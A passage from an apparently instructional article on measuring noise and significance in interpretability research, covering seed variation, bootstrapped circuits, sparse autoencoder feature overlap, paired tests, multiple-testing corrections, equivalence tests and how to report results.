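| Prompts | Reword the question or template | That wording |
| Judge model | Rerun the judge, then try another | That judge |
| Seed of the tool | Refit the probe, SAE or explainer | That fit |
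| Seed of the model or fine-tuning run | Train again | That checkpoint |
| Choice of model | Test other models | Those models |
| Hardware | Rerun on another processor | That machine |

More data from one row doesn't reduce the variation from another. If a researcher trains S probes with different seeds and tests them all on the same N examples, the variance of their average score is roughly

variance = σ_seed² / S + σ_example² / N

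Suppose accuracy is 80%, which makes σ_example 40 percentage points, and suppose σ_seed is 3 points. One probe tested on 1,000 examples has a standard error of 1.3 points from the examples alone and 3.3 points in total. With 4,000 examples, the standard error from the examples halves, but the total only falls to 3.1. Averaging four probes trained with different seeds, all tested on the original 1,000 examples, would reduce the total to 2.0.

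### Bootstrapping the examples

The bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on the particular examples in a dataset. The researcher draws N examples at random, with replacement, from the original N, so some appear several times and others not at all, and then recalculates the result. Repeating this many times shows roughly how much the result would vary across fresh datasets.

Suppose a researcher looks for a circuit by patching each edge (a connection between two components) and measuring how much the output changes on three prompts. The two edges with the largest average effect form the circuit.

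| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge A | 9 | 8 | 10 | 9.0 |
| Edge B | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3.7 |
| Edge C | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3.3 |

The full dataset gives the circuit {A, B}. A bootstrap sample of prompts (1, 1, 3) gives the same circuit, but samples (2, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 2) give {A, C}.

The Jaccard index measures how much two circuits overlap by dividing the number of edges they share by the number of distinct edges in either. {A, B} and {A, C} share one edge out of three, so their index is 0.33, and two identical circuits have an index of 1. The three pairs of circuits here average 0.56. Edge A is in every circuit, while B and C are so close that which one is included depends on which prompts were drawn.

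### Circuits that change with the sample

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) ran this kind of test on real models in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, starting with the effects of single edges in GPT-2 small. When they computed each effect exactly, by patching, its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. Exact patching is slow, so most researchers estimate the effects from gradients. With edge attribution patching, a common gradient-based estimate, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

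An average over many prompts can be precise even when scores vary widely between prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error is 10%. Circuits are less stable than averages because the circuit-finding procedure either keeps or drops each edge, so a small change in an edge's score can change the outcome if the score is near the cut-off.

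Méloux and colleagues made 100 bootstrap datasets for each task and used each one to search for a circuit with a refined version of the gradient method. The tasks were naming a year later than one in the prompt, identifying the indirect object of a sentence, and making a verb agree with its subject. Averaged over models and tasks, the Jaccard index between circuits was 0.561. Two circuits of 20 edges with that overlap would have about 14 in common. This is far above chance, since two random sets of 20 from GPT-2 small's 32,491 possible edges would rarely share any.

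| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | Not listed | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Indirect object | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The base and Instruct versions of Llama were about equally stable, and both were less stable than GPT-2 small. The experiment didn't compare the two versions' circuits with each other, so it doesn't show whether they are the same. On the indirect-object task, two circuits from the same Llama model overlap by only 0.34 to 0.39 on average, so an overlap of 0.35 between a base circuit and an Instruct circuit would not be evidence that fine-tuning changed anything.

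The average overlap of 0.561 may not carry over to other datasets. With newly generated datasets instead of bootstrap samples, the average overlap was 0.790. This gap is puzzling because bootstrap samples are supposed to imitate fresh data. For the Llama base model on the indirect-object task, the circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment and on 15% with the new datasets, so the underlying data may have differed in some other way.

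The choice of settings mattered even more than the choice of examples. In Llama Instruct, on the task with years, the same method run with two different settings found circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.086, yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often (on 20% and 19% of prompts). Measuring how well each circuit reproduces the model's answers would not have revealed the difference. However, circuits do seem to share a stable core. The 330 circuits found in GPT-2 small under varied settings and data contained only 464 distinct edges in total, and a handful of those edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

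Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. In the table above, only GPT-2 small on verb agreement meets this threshold. The threshold is hard for small circuits to meet. Swapping one edge in a six-edge circuit lowers the index to 5/7, or 0.71. A circuit needs at least nine edges for the index to stay at 0.8 after a single swap, and several of the Llama circuits for indirect objects had fewer.

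### Neurons, prompts and judges

Results from passages that test the same neuron are not independent, because a poor description tends to fail on many of them. The sparse model's score is based on 2,000 judgements, from 20 passages for each of 100 neurons. Treating these judgements as independent would give a standard error of about 0.008, but the published interval implies about 0.023 because of this clustering. A bootstrap should therefore resample whole neurons, keeping all of each neuron's passages.

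Prompts and judges add variation that resampling neurons cannot show. *Building Better Activation Oracles* warns that language model judges are noisy on open-ended answers and that several of its measures depend on the question's wording. For yes-or-no questions, AUROC changed much less with the wording than accuracy did. Explainers also give different answers to the same question. On a test with secret words, the original explainer was right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers sampled ten answers per item and kept only the items where at least eight agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items remained.

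Some judge errors are the same on every run, so an error bar can't reveal them. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek and had a language model judge their grammar. A bug put a stray marker in front of one model's otherwise correct answers, and the judge failed them for it. Rerunning the judge would probably have given the same result every time. Fixing the bug turned the model's apparent loss in grammar into a gain. Reading a few dozen judgements for each model is a better safeguard against such errors than rerunning the judge.

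### SAEs trained from different seeds

A refitted tool can get the same score as the original and still contain different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the seed. Because features have no fixed order, they used an algorithm that pairs each feature with one in the other SAE and maximizes the average similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

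SAEs trained on the Pythia layer with different seeds shared only 42% of their 32,768 features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Training more SAEs on the Pythia layer only slowly reduced the share of features found in a single SAE. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight.

Earlier studies had found less variation between seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs at three layers were robust to the choice of seed, based on two seeds. Paulo and Belrose cite work that found over 90% of features shared between seeds in GPT-2, but with smaller SAEs and an older activation function. In their own tests, overlap was also higher for SAEs with that activation function, and it fell as the number of features increased.

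Overlap also depends on depth. In Pythia, it was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. A comparison of features between layers therefore needs to check the overlap between seeds at each depth. Paulo and Belrose also learned that the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, had initialised every SAE from the same seed, so features from different layers may match better than they would if the SAEs had been initialised independently.

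Features that appeared in more SAEs had better descriptions on average, but unshared features can still be meaningful. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked at what the unstable features contribute. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and estimated the probability that each feature reappears under a new seed. The average was about 0.75, and most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. That average is well above 42%, but the two studies used different models and SAE sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

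Removing the stable features damaged the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio that roughly compensates for how seldom unstable features fire. Unstable features more often responded to fragments of words or to punctuation. Their individual directions changed between seeds, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. Low feature overlap between two SAEs may therefore exaggerate how differently they represent the model's activations.

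The amount of training data matters too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens came close to the reference on loss recovered but contained only 2% of the reference's features under a strict matching rule. With 50 million tokens, the share was 29%. Explanation scores didn't consistently improve with more data, and in some settings were higher with less. The 29% may be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks, since Paulo and Belrose found that two fully trained SAEs can share as little as 30% of their features.

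The same pair of SAEs can look much more consistent by one measure of overlap than by another, so researchers should also check which measure a paper reports. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three: the average similarity of each feature to its nearest counterpart, the share of features whose nearest counterpart has a similarity above 0.7, and the stricter share used by Paulo and Belrose.

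### Repeating the fine-tuning

The study of Greek reasoning gives the clearest measurement of variation between fine-tuning runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model three times on the same data, changing only the seed, which set the starting values of the LoRA matrices and the order of the data. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question test, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a range of 7.7. The researchers put the sampling error for a test of this size at ±3.4 points and describe the variation from training as roughly twice as large. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, the standard deviation from sampling is 1.7 points, and the one from training is about 2.5 times as large.

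They ran this check late in the project. Every effect of data or training recipe they had measured was smaller than 7.7 points, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written.

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. Assuming normally distributed scores, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Two runs scored near 76 and one near 69, so the seed may occasionally cause a bad run rather than shift every score a little. In the lowest-scoring run, the model left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the others.

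These scores measure the model's accuracy on a benchmark, so the 4.4 points can't serve as the noise floor for a probe or an SAE. Each score needs its own noise floor, since even in this study other measurements were much steadier. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. Szablewski and colleagues likewise found that their interpretability scores for the cake variants barely changed with the order of the training data.

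### Resampling models instead of pairs

In their main experiment, Armstrong and colleagues transferred a refusal direction from one instruction-tuned model to another, using maps fitted on general text. Averaged across 100 pairs of models, the transferred direction recovered 54% of the effect of the target model's own direction. The uncertainty of that average depends heavily on what they resampled to estimate it.

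| What varied | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Prompts and map data (range over five seeds) | 53–55% |
| Pairs of models (95% interval) | 47–59% |
| Models (95% interval) | 37–70% |

The 100 pairs involve only 11 models. Average recovery was 12% when Qwen2.5-7B was the target and 81% when Gemma 2 2B was, and each target appears in ten pairs. Resampling pairs treats those ten results as independent, although they all depend on the same target. Armstrong and colleagues therefore resampled models and weighted each pair by the product of how many times its source and target were drawn, so a pair whose source was drawn twice and target three times counted six times. Resampling models made the intervals two to three times wider across their experiments.

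The range over seeds is the right one for predicting what the same experiment would show on these 11 models with new prompts. For claims about models in general, the interval from resampling models is better, but it may still be too narrow because the 11 models come from only five families. The layers of one model aren't independent observations either.

### The same code on another GPU

Even with a fixed seed, results can change with the hardware. Processors may vary in the order they add numbers and in how they round them, and optimisation can amplify the resulting tiny differences.

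Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, encountered this while testing ways to detect misleading interventions. They added hidden pathways to pretrained models that stay inactive on normal prompts but can produce the expected answer when an intervention activates them. They therefore knew which successful interventions had worked through the wrong mechanism, and they measured how well various scores identified these.

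Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different GPU with the same code, settings and seed. One detector's AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.51, and the other five fell by 0.04 to 0.11. The number of successes through the wrong mechanism dropped from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853. Liu and Chen attribute these changes to differences in the matrix decompositions and the trained intervention directions. The two runs therefore tested the detectors on partly different interventions.

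On a broader test that included unsuccessful interventions, no AUROC changed by more than 0.05. The large changes came from a small subset of one configuration's results, so a change of 0.21 is possible but not typical. The effect should be far smaller for a plain probe on saved activations. But if a researcher runs the base model on one machine and the variant on another, any hardware effect becomes part of the measured difference between the models. It is safer to run both on the same machine and to treat a change of hardware like a change of seed.

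### Measuring the noise floor on a small budget

A researcher can get a usable estimate before the main comparison by starting with the cheapest repetitions:

1. Decide what the claim covers. A claim about one chat model needs new examples and refitted tools, while a claim about chat tuning also needs other chat models.
2. Save the result for every example and neuron, then bootstrap them. This requires no further model runs.
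3. Rerun one configuration with nothing changed. Any difference comes from the hardware, from random sampling of answers or from the judge.
4. Rescore one set of outputs with a reworded prompt and a second judge, for both models. What matters is whether the difference between the models changes, since a judge that is equally strict with both affects the comparison much less.
5. Refit the tool with a second seed at several layers of both models. If the procedure includes choosing a layer, repeat that choice as well.

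Two seeds at each of several layers are more useful than three seeds at one layer. If d is the difference between the two scores in a configuration and k is the number of configurations, the noise floor is

s = √(Σd² / 2k)

Suppose a researcher compares two models at four layers each and fits every probe twice. The differences between the two fits in each of the eight pairs are 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 4, 1 and 2 percentage points. Their squares sum to 40, so the standard deviation between fits is s = √(40/16), or about 1.6 points, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 3.0. Three seeds at a single layer with the same standard deviation would give an interval of 0.8 to 9.9. Fitting in pairs requires eight extra fits, but averaging each pair also makes the main results more precise.

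The formula assumes the noise is similar in every configuration. If the differences are clearly larger near the output or in one of the models, the researcher should calculate s separately there. For a difference between two models with one fit each, the standard deviation from refitting is √2 times s, or 2.2 points in this example.

A team with a small budget usually can't retrain the model. Public model families trained with several seeds, such as Pythia, can give a rough idea of how much a method's score varies between training runs. Otherwise, the report should name the checkpoint it tested and limit its claim to that checkpoint.

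## Deciding whether a small difference is real

Whether a difference exceeds the noise depends on how many features a researcher scored, how strongly the two models' scores correlate, how much refitting changes the scores, and how many comparisons the researcher made. An invented example shows how much each factor matters.

A researcher scores 100 SAE features at one layer of a base model and 100 at the same layer of its fine-tuned variant. The explanation scores average 0.76 for the base model and 0.74 for the variant, with a standard deviation of 0.15 across features in each model. The researcher made the two SAEs by further training copies of a single SAE, one on each model, so every feature in one has a counterpart in the other.

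### Pairing the features

If the researcher ignores the counterparts, the standard error of the difference is √(0.15²/100 + 0.15²/100), or 0.021. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, which gives 0.02 ± 0.042, so the variant could be clearly worse or slightly better.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions, and the same reasoning applies to matched features. The researcher subtracts one score from the other for each feature and then averages the differences. A feature that is easy to describe in the base model is usually easy to describe in the variant too, so much of the variation between features cancels:

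SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ · SE_A · SE_B)

Here SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two averages (0.015 each) and ρ is the correlation between the paired scores. With ρ = 0.8, the standard error falls to 0.0095 and the interval to ±0.019. The interval for the gap now runs from 0.001 to 0.039, and the p-value is 0.038, just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

The result depends heavily on that 0.8. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured how well individual features keep their scores when one part of the scoring procedure changes. It used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. For detection scores, this correlation was only 0.18 in Pythia-160M and 0.07 in Apertus-8B when the researchers drew new random passages. When they kept the passages and reworded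 the descriptions, it was 0.82 and 0.93.

A paired correlation of 0.8 is therefore plausible for detection only if the researcher tests both models on the same passages. If the researcher draws separate passages for each model, the correlation would probably be 0.18 or less, and the interval would be at least ±0.038, hardly narrower than without pairing. Fuzzing scores correlated weakly even when only the wording changed (0.24 and 0.27), so pairing would help them much less. This is a reason to use detection alongside fuzzing for small differences, although van der Ben and colleagues tested only one layer in each of two models.

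They suggest treating scores with caution if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5. This matters most for claims about *which* features are easiest to describe. An average can still be precise when the individual scores are noisy, but it has to include more features.

Averaging repeated measurements also makes small differences easier to detect. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example using HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models with about 50% accuracy, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of 11 percentage points to reach p < 0.05. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing removes the variation that comes from some problems being harder for both models, while averaging removes the randomness in each answer. Explanation scores can be averaged in the same way, by scoring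 each feature on several separately drawn sets of passages.

### Adding the seeds

So far, the interval covers only the choice of features. Suppose that further training of an SAE with a different seed shifts a model's average score with a standard deviation of 0.015. With n features and S seeds per model, the variance of the difference is roughly

variance = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n + 2τ²/S

where σ is the standard deviation between features (0.15) and τ the one between seeds (0.015). With one seed each, the standard error rises to 0.023.

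| Analysis | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired features | 0.021 | −0.022 to 0.062 |
| Paired features | 0.0095 | 0.001 to 0.039 |
| Paired features, one seed per model | 0.023 | −0.026 to 0.066 |

The last interval is ±0.046, wider than the unpaired one. More features would barely narrow it, because they only measure the same two fits more precisely. Even with 10,000 features, it would be ±0.042.

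The same problem arises when researchers compare language models themselves. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. Significant differences between them appeared more often than chance would predict on one question-answering benchmark, and less often on another benchmark. A difference that is significant across questions can therefore come from the seed alone.

Using the same seeds for both models may help if a seed that produces a good SAE for one tends to produce a good one for the other. If the seed effects had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would shrink from ±0.046 to ±0.035, which is still too wide. The researcher would need several seeds to show this correlation exists.

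With very few seeds, whether a difference is statistically significant can depend on the choice of test. In *When +1% Is Not Enough*, Du (2025) trained small image and text classifiers with and without minor changes to the training method, using three seeds each. On news headlines, two changes raised accuracy by 0.64 and 1.03 percentage points. An unpaired t-test gave p-values of 0.03 and 0.003, whereas a paired sign-flip test gave 0.24 for both.

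The sign-flip test asks how often randomly reversing the signs of the paired differences would produce an average at least as large as the real one. Three differences have only eight patterns of signs, and two of these always match or exceed the real average, so the p-value can't fall below about 0.25. Du accepts this limit as a guard against overclaiming, and expects the procedure to detect moderate effects with reasonable power from five seeds. But by the same arithmetic, five seeds can't give a p-value below 0.0625, so a researcher needs at least six to get below 0.05.

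The t-test can give a lower p-value because it assumes that the scores are normally distributed, which three values are too few to confirm. Reporting a t-based interval with three seeds is reasonable if the researcher states this assumption and shows all three values.

### How many features and seeds to collect

Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size. Miller gives a formula for the sample size, which for 80% power at the 0.05 threshold becomes

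n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · v / δ²

where δ is the difference to detect and v is the variance of the difference between two features' scores. In the invented comparison, v is 0.045 without pairing and 0.009 with it. Detecting a gap of 0.02 therefore takes about 880 features per model unpaired and about 180 paired, before allowing for seeds.

If the true gap is 0.02, a study with 100 paired features has only about a 56% chance of detecting it (its power). The gaps that reach significance will average about 0.027, because overestimates are more likely to do so. A barely significant gap from a small study is therefore probably too large, even if the difference is real.

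When seeds vary too, one seed per model is not enough, no matter how many features are used. 80% power requires a standard error of about 0.007, but with one seed per model, seed variation alone contributes 0.021. With 1,000 paired features, the researcher would need about a dozen seeds per model. If that is impractical, it is better to plan to detect only a larger difference or to limit the claim to the two fitted SAEs.

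A small pilot study can provide estimates of σ, ρ and τ, but it should use different features from the main study. Adding features until the result becomes significant would raise the false-positive rate.

### Twelve layers

Suppose the researcher compared the models at 12 layers and found the gap of 0.02 at one of them. If the models were equal at every layer and the layers' errors were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 46%.

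*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without correction for the number of tests, the analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper reproduces the error in a BERT model with random weights by testing many directions at every layer for a correlation with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews. Several correlations are significant at the 0.05 level, but according to the paper, these weak correlations should disappear after correction.

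The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/12, or 0.0042. The paired p-value of 0.038 is above this threshold, so the difference is not significant after correction. The corrected interval is ±0.027, so the gap would have to exceed 0.027 to be significant.

Holm's method also limits the chance of any false positive to 5% but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, stopping at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. It compares the k-th smallest p-value with 0.05k/12, finds the largest k that passes, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant.

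The table shows invented p-values for the five layers with the strongest results. The fifth is the layer discussed so far. The other seven layers all have p-values above 0.1.

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| 0.0044 | 0.0042 | 0.0045 | 0.0083 |
| 0.011 | 0.0042 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 |
| 0.016 | 0.0042 | 0.0056 | 0.0167 |
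| 0.038 | 0.0042 | 0.0063 | 0.0208 |

One layer passes under Bonferroni, two under Holm and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm suits claims about particular layers because it gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni and never accepts fewer results. Bonferroni is still convenient for confidence intervals, because the researcher only has to widen each one.

Controlling the false discovery rate makes more sense when screening hundreds of features for further study, where a few false leads do little harm. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses it to select 129 SAE features and suggests reporting that at most 10% of them are false positives, which slightly overstates the guarantee. The method keeps the *expected* share at or below 10% over many repetitions, but the share in any one set can be higher. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open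 problems, still lists multiple-testing methods for screening thousands of neurons among the contributions statisticians could make.

Planning fewer comparisons is often the simplest solution. *REFORM-3D* (2026), which evaluates models for three-dimensional medical images, corrects its paired bootstrap intervals for three contrasts chosen in advance. With three planned layers, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0167. The count should include every comparison the researcher could have reported, so testing three layers with four scores counts as 12 comparisons.

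### Testing the whole curve

To test whether fine-tuning lowers explanation scores in general, the researcher can average the gap over the 12 layers and test that average once, instead of testing each layer. If each layer has its own pair of SAEs and the errors are independent, the standard error falls from 0.023 to 0.023/√12, or 0.007. An average gap of 0.02 would then have an interval of about ±0.013 and pass the test comfortably, even though no single layer's gap does.

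Averaging the gap across layers reduces noise because each layer adds new features and new fits. It doesn't reduce errors that all the layers share, such as a judge's bias or an unusual fine-tuning run. The average can hide a local difference. If the variant scores 0.02 lower at one layer and the same at the others, the average gap across more than ten layers is less than 0.002.

A permutation test can look for a difference anywhere on the curve. For probes tested on the same examples at every layer, it works as follows:

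1. Calculate the gap divided by its standard error at each layer, and keep the largest absolute value.
2. For each example, randomly decide whether to swap the base model's and the variant's results. If they are swapped, swap them at every layer.
3. Recalculate the largest value, and repeat this several thousand times.
4. The p-value is the share of these values that are at least as large as the real one, counting the real one too.

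Swapping all the layers together preserves the correlation between them, so the test is less strict than Bonferroni when neighbouring layers give similar results. A small p-value shows that the curves differ at one or more layers. It accounts only for variation from the choice of examples, so variation between fits must still be handled separately.

### Nested data

Explanation scores are also grouped by feature and by SAE, and ignoring such groups can make the standard error far too small. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For one Anthropic model, the standard error was 0.44 when the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 after accounting for the shared passages.

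Averaging the passages for each feature first, as in the invented comparison, deals with one level of grouping. A mixed model can handle several levels at once:

score = layer + model + (model × layer) + feature + fit + error

The first three terms are the effects of interest, and the model × layer term measures whether the gap changes with depth. The feature and fit terms are random effects, so the analysis treats them as samples from a larger population and estimates how much they vary. Van der Ben and colleagues used a random-effects model and found that the choices of corpus, passages, describer and wording together accounted for more of the variance in explanation scores than the type of SAE did.

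A mixed model can't make up for missing repetitions. With only one fit per network at a given layer, it can't separate the effect of the fit from the effect of the network. A cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups, has a similar limit and becomes unreliable with only a few groups.

Researchers choose analysis settings deliberately instead of drawing them at random. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small with thousands of combinations of published settings and turned each circuit into a standard written claim. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different claims 73% of the time. The most common claim attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the next most common to late layers. Standardising the evaluation metric, the most influential setting, reduced the disagreement only to 59%.

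Mahale did not calculate p-values across the settings because the settings were not a random sample. Instead, Mahale set a threshold of 20% disagreement in advance and required the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed it. The study covers one model and one task, and explanation scores may well be more stable than circuits. Still, a researcher who finds a gap of 0.02 should repeat the analysis with a few other reasonable settings and report whether the gap keeps its sign.

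### Comparing separate significance tests

Two models don't necessarily differ just because only one of them significantly beats its baseline, though researchers sometimes draw that conclusion. Suppose the base model beats its baseline by 0.04 and the variant beats its own by 0.03, each with a standard error of 0.018. The p-values are 0.03 and 0.10. But the difference between the models is 0.01, with a standard error of 0.025 if the two estimates are treated as independent. That gives a p-value of about 0.7, so these results provide almost no evidence that the models differ.

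van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, tested whether fine-tuning on unrelated data could pass on a preference for particular animals, actors or politicians. The effect was larger for both politicians and actors than for animals, but only the difference for politicians was significant. This doesn't show that the effect differs between politicians and actors, which would require comparing the two directly.

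The study used five fine-tuning seeds and did not correct for the number of animals and people tested. The justification given is that it makes claims only about the general pattern and counts each animal or person as one replication. That is reasonable as long as nobody later picks out a single animal or person as a significant result.

Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is unreliable too. Two scores 0.08 apart, each with an interval of ±0.05, have overlapping intervals but differ significantly (p ≈ 0.03). The right check is whether a confidence interval for the difference itself excludes zero.

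In the explanation scores published by Korznikov and colleagues, the sparse model beat the dense model with equal loss by 0.261, and the published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.034. All the models share one training seed, so this standard error leaves out variation between seeds, but that variation would need a standard deviation of about 0.09 per model for the confidence interval to include zero. The wider dense model scored 0.062 above the dense model with equal loss. That difference has a standard error of about 0.038 and a p-value of about 0.10, so the experiment doesn't establish that the wider dense model is easier to describe.

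### Claiming that there is no difference

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that two models are equal. The interval from −0.026 to 0.066 includes zero, but it also includes a gap three times as large as the one observed.

In an equivalence test, the researcher first sets a margin, the largest difference in either direction that they would consider unimportant. They then test whether the difference is above the lower margin and whether it is below the upper one. Both tests pass at the 0.05 level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margins.

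Suppose the equivalence margin is 0.03 and the gap at another layer is 0.005. An analysis that pairs features but ignores variation between seeds gives a 90% interval of −0.011 to 0.021. This lies within the margin, so the two fitted SAEs count as equivalent. Including seed variation widens the interval to −0.033 to 0.043, which extends past the margin in both directions, so the data are inconclusive about whether fine-tuning left the score unchanged.

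A difference can also be real but unimportant. In the paired analysis, the gap of 0.02 is significantly different from zero but well within a margin of 0.05.

The margin should come from the purpose of the comparison, not from the data. An auditor deciding whether to reuse feature descriptions might accept a loss of 0.05, because the descriptions would still be good enough to find the relevant features. A researcher who chose the margin after seeing the interval could prove almost any two models equivalent. Showing equivalence also requires a lot of data. To show with 80% power that two equal models differ by less than 0.02, the researcher would need about 190 paired features, even if seeds had no effect.

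### Judging a published gap of 0.025

*Building Better Activation Oracles* reports a layer sweep with three seeds per layer, in which layer 22 beat layer 18 by 0.025. The error bars are 95% intervals for the average over seeds, which is the right choice for a claim about training explainers on these layers.

With three seeds per layer, an unpaired t-test reaches p < 0.05 only if the standard deviation between seeds is below about 0.011. The researchers used the same three seed numbers throughout, so a paired analysis is possible, but a sign-flip test on three pairs could not give a p-value below 0.25.

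They also picked layer 22 because it performed best in the sweep. If they had compared five other layers with layer 18 as well, making six comparisons, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0083, and the standard deviation would have to be below about 0.006 for the difference to pass. The paper doesn't mention a correction. By contrast, the gain of 0.066 from replacing a training dataset would pass an uncorrected test with a standard deviation of up to 0.029.

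Running several seeds on the same test questions also doesn't measure how much the results depend on the choice of questions, as Wang warns. The benchmark combines 11 tests, some of which use noisy language model judges. A different selection of tests could change a gap of 0.025, though comparing layers on the same questions reduces this risk somewhat.

The result is therefore suggestive, and rerunning these two layers with more seeds would be worthwhile before citing it as a fact about depth. Someone who just needs to choose a layer can still use layer 22, because it takes no more compute than layer 18 and the evidence, though weak, favours it.

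### Reporting the result

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues point out in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) that the field has no standard system for auditing experiments. Most of the available guidance still agrees on the basics. Miller recommends a table with the difference, its standard error, its 95% interval and the correlation between the paired scores. For explanation scores, van der Ben and colleagues add the text corpus, the number of passages and how the researcher chose them, the number of random draws, the describer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability.

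The report should also define every ±. With five seeds and a standard deviation of 0.015, the standard error is 0.007 and the 95% interval is ±0.019, so "0.74 ± 0.015" could be mistaken for a 95% interval and make the result look more precise than it is. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) states that its ± values are standard deviations over seeds, not standard errors. It also labels a result from two seeds as descriptive.

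The table suggests wording for possible outcomes of the invented comparison. The figures in the row on repeated fits are new.

| Outcome | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| Passes with paired features, one fit per model | "In these two fitted SAEs, the variant's features scored 0.02 lower on average (95% interval 0.001 to 0.039, covering the choice of features only)." |
| Fails once seeds are included | "The comparison was inconclusive. The variant's average score could be up to 0.066 lower or 0.026 higher than the base model's." |
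| Passes at one layer but not after correction | "One of 12 layers had a gap of 0.02 (uncorrected p = 0.04). It did not pass correction and needs testing on new features." |
| Passes with repeated fits | "Across 12 fits per model, the variant scored 0.02 lower (95% interval 0.006 to 0.034). This applies to the one variant tested." |
| Lies within a margin set in advance | "The average scores of the two fitted SAEs differed by less than 0.03, the margin set before the experiment." |

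Phrases such as "a trend towards significance" or "directionally lower" are best avoided for inconclusive results, because they suggest a finding without giving its size or uncertainty. "No difference" should describe only results that pass an equivalence test.
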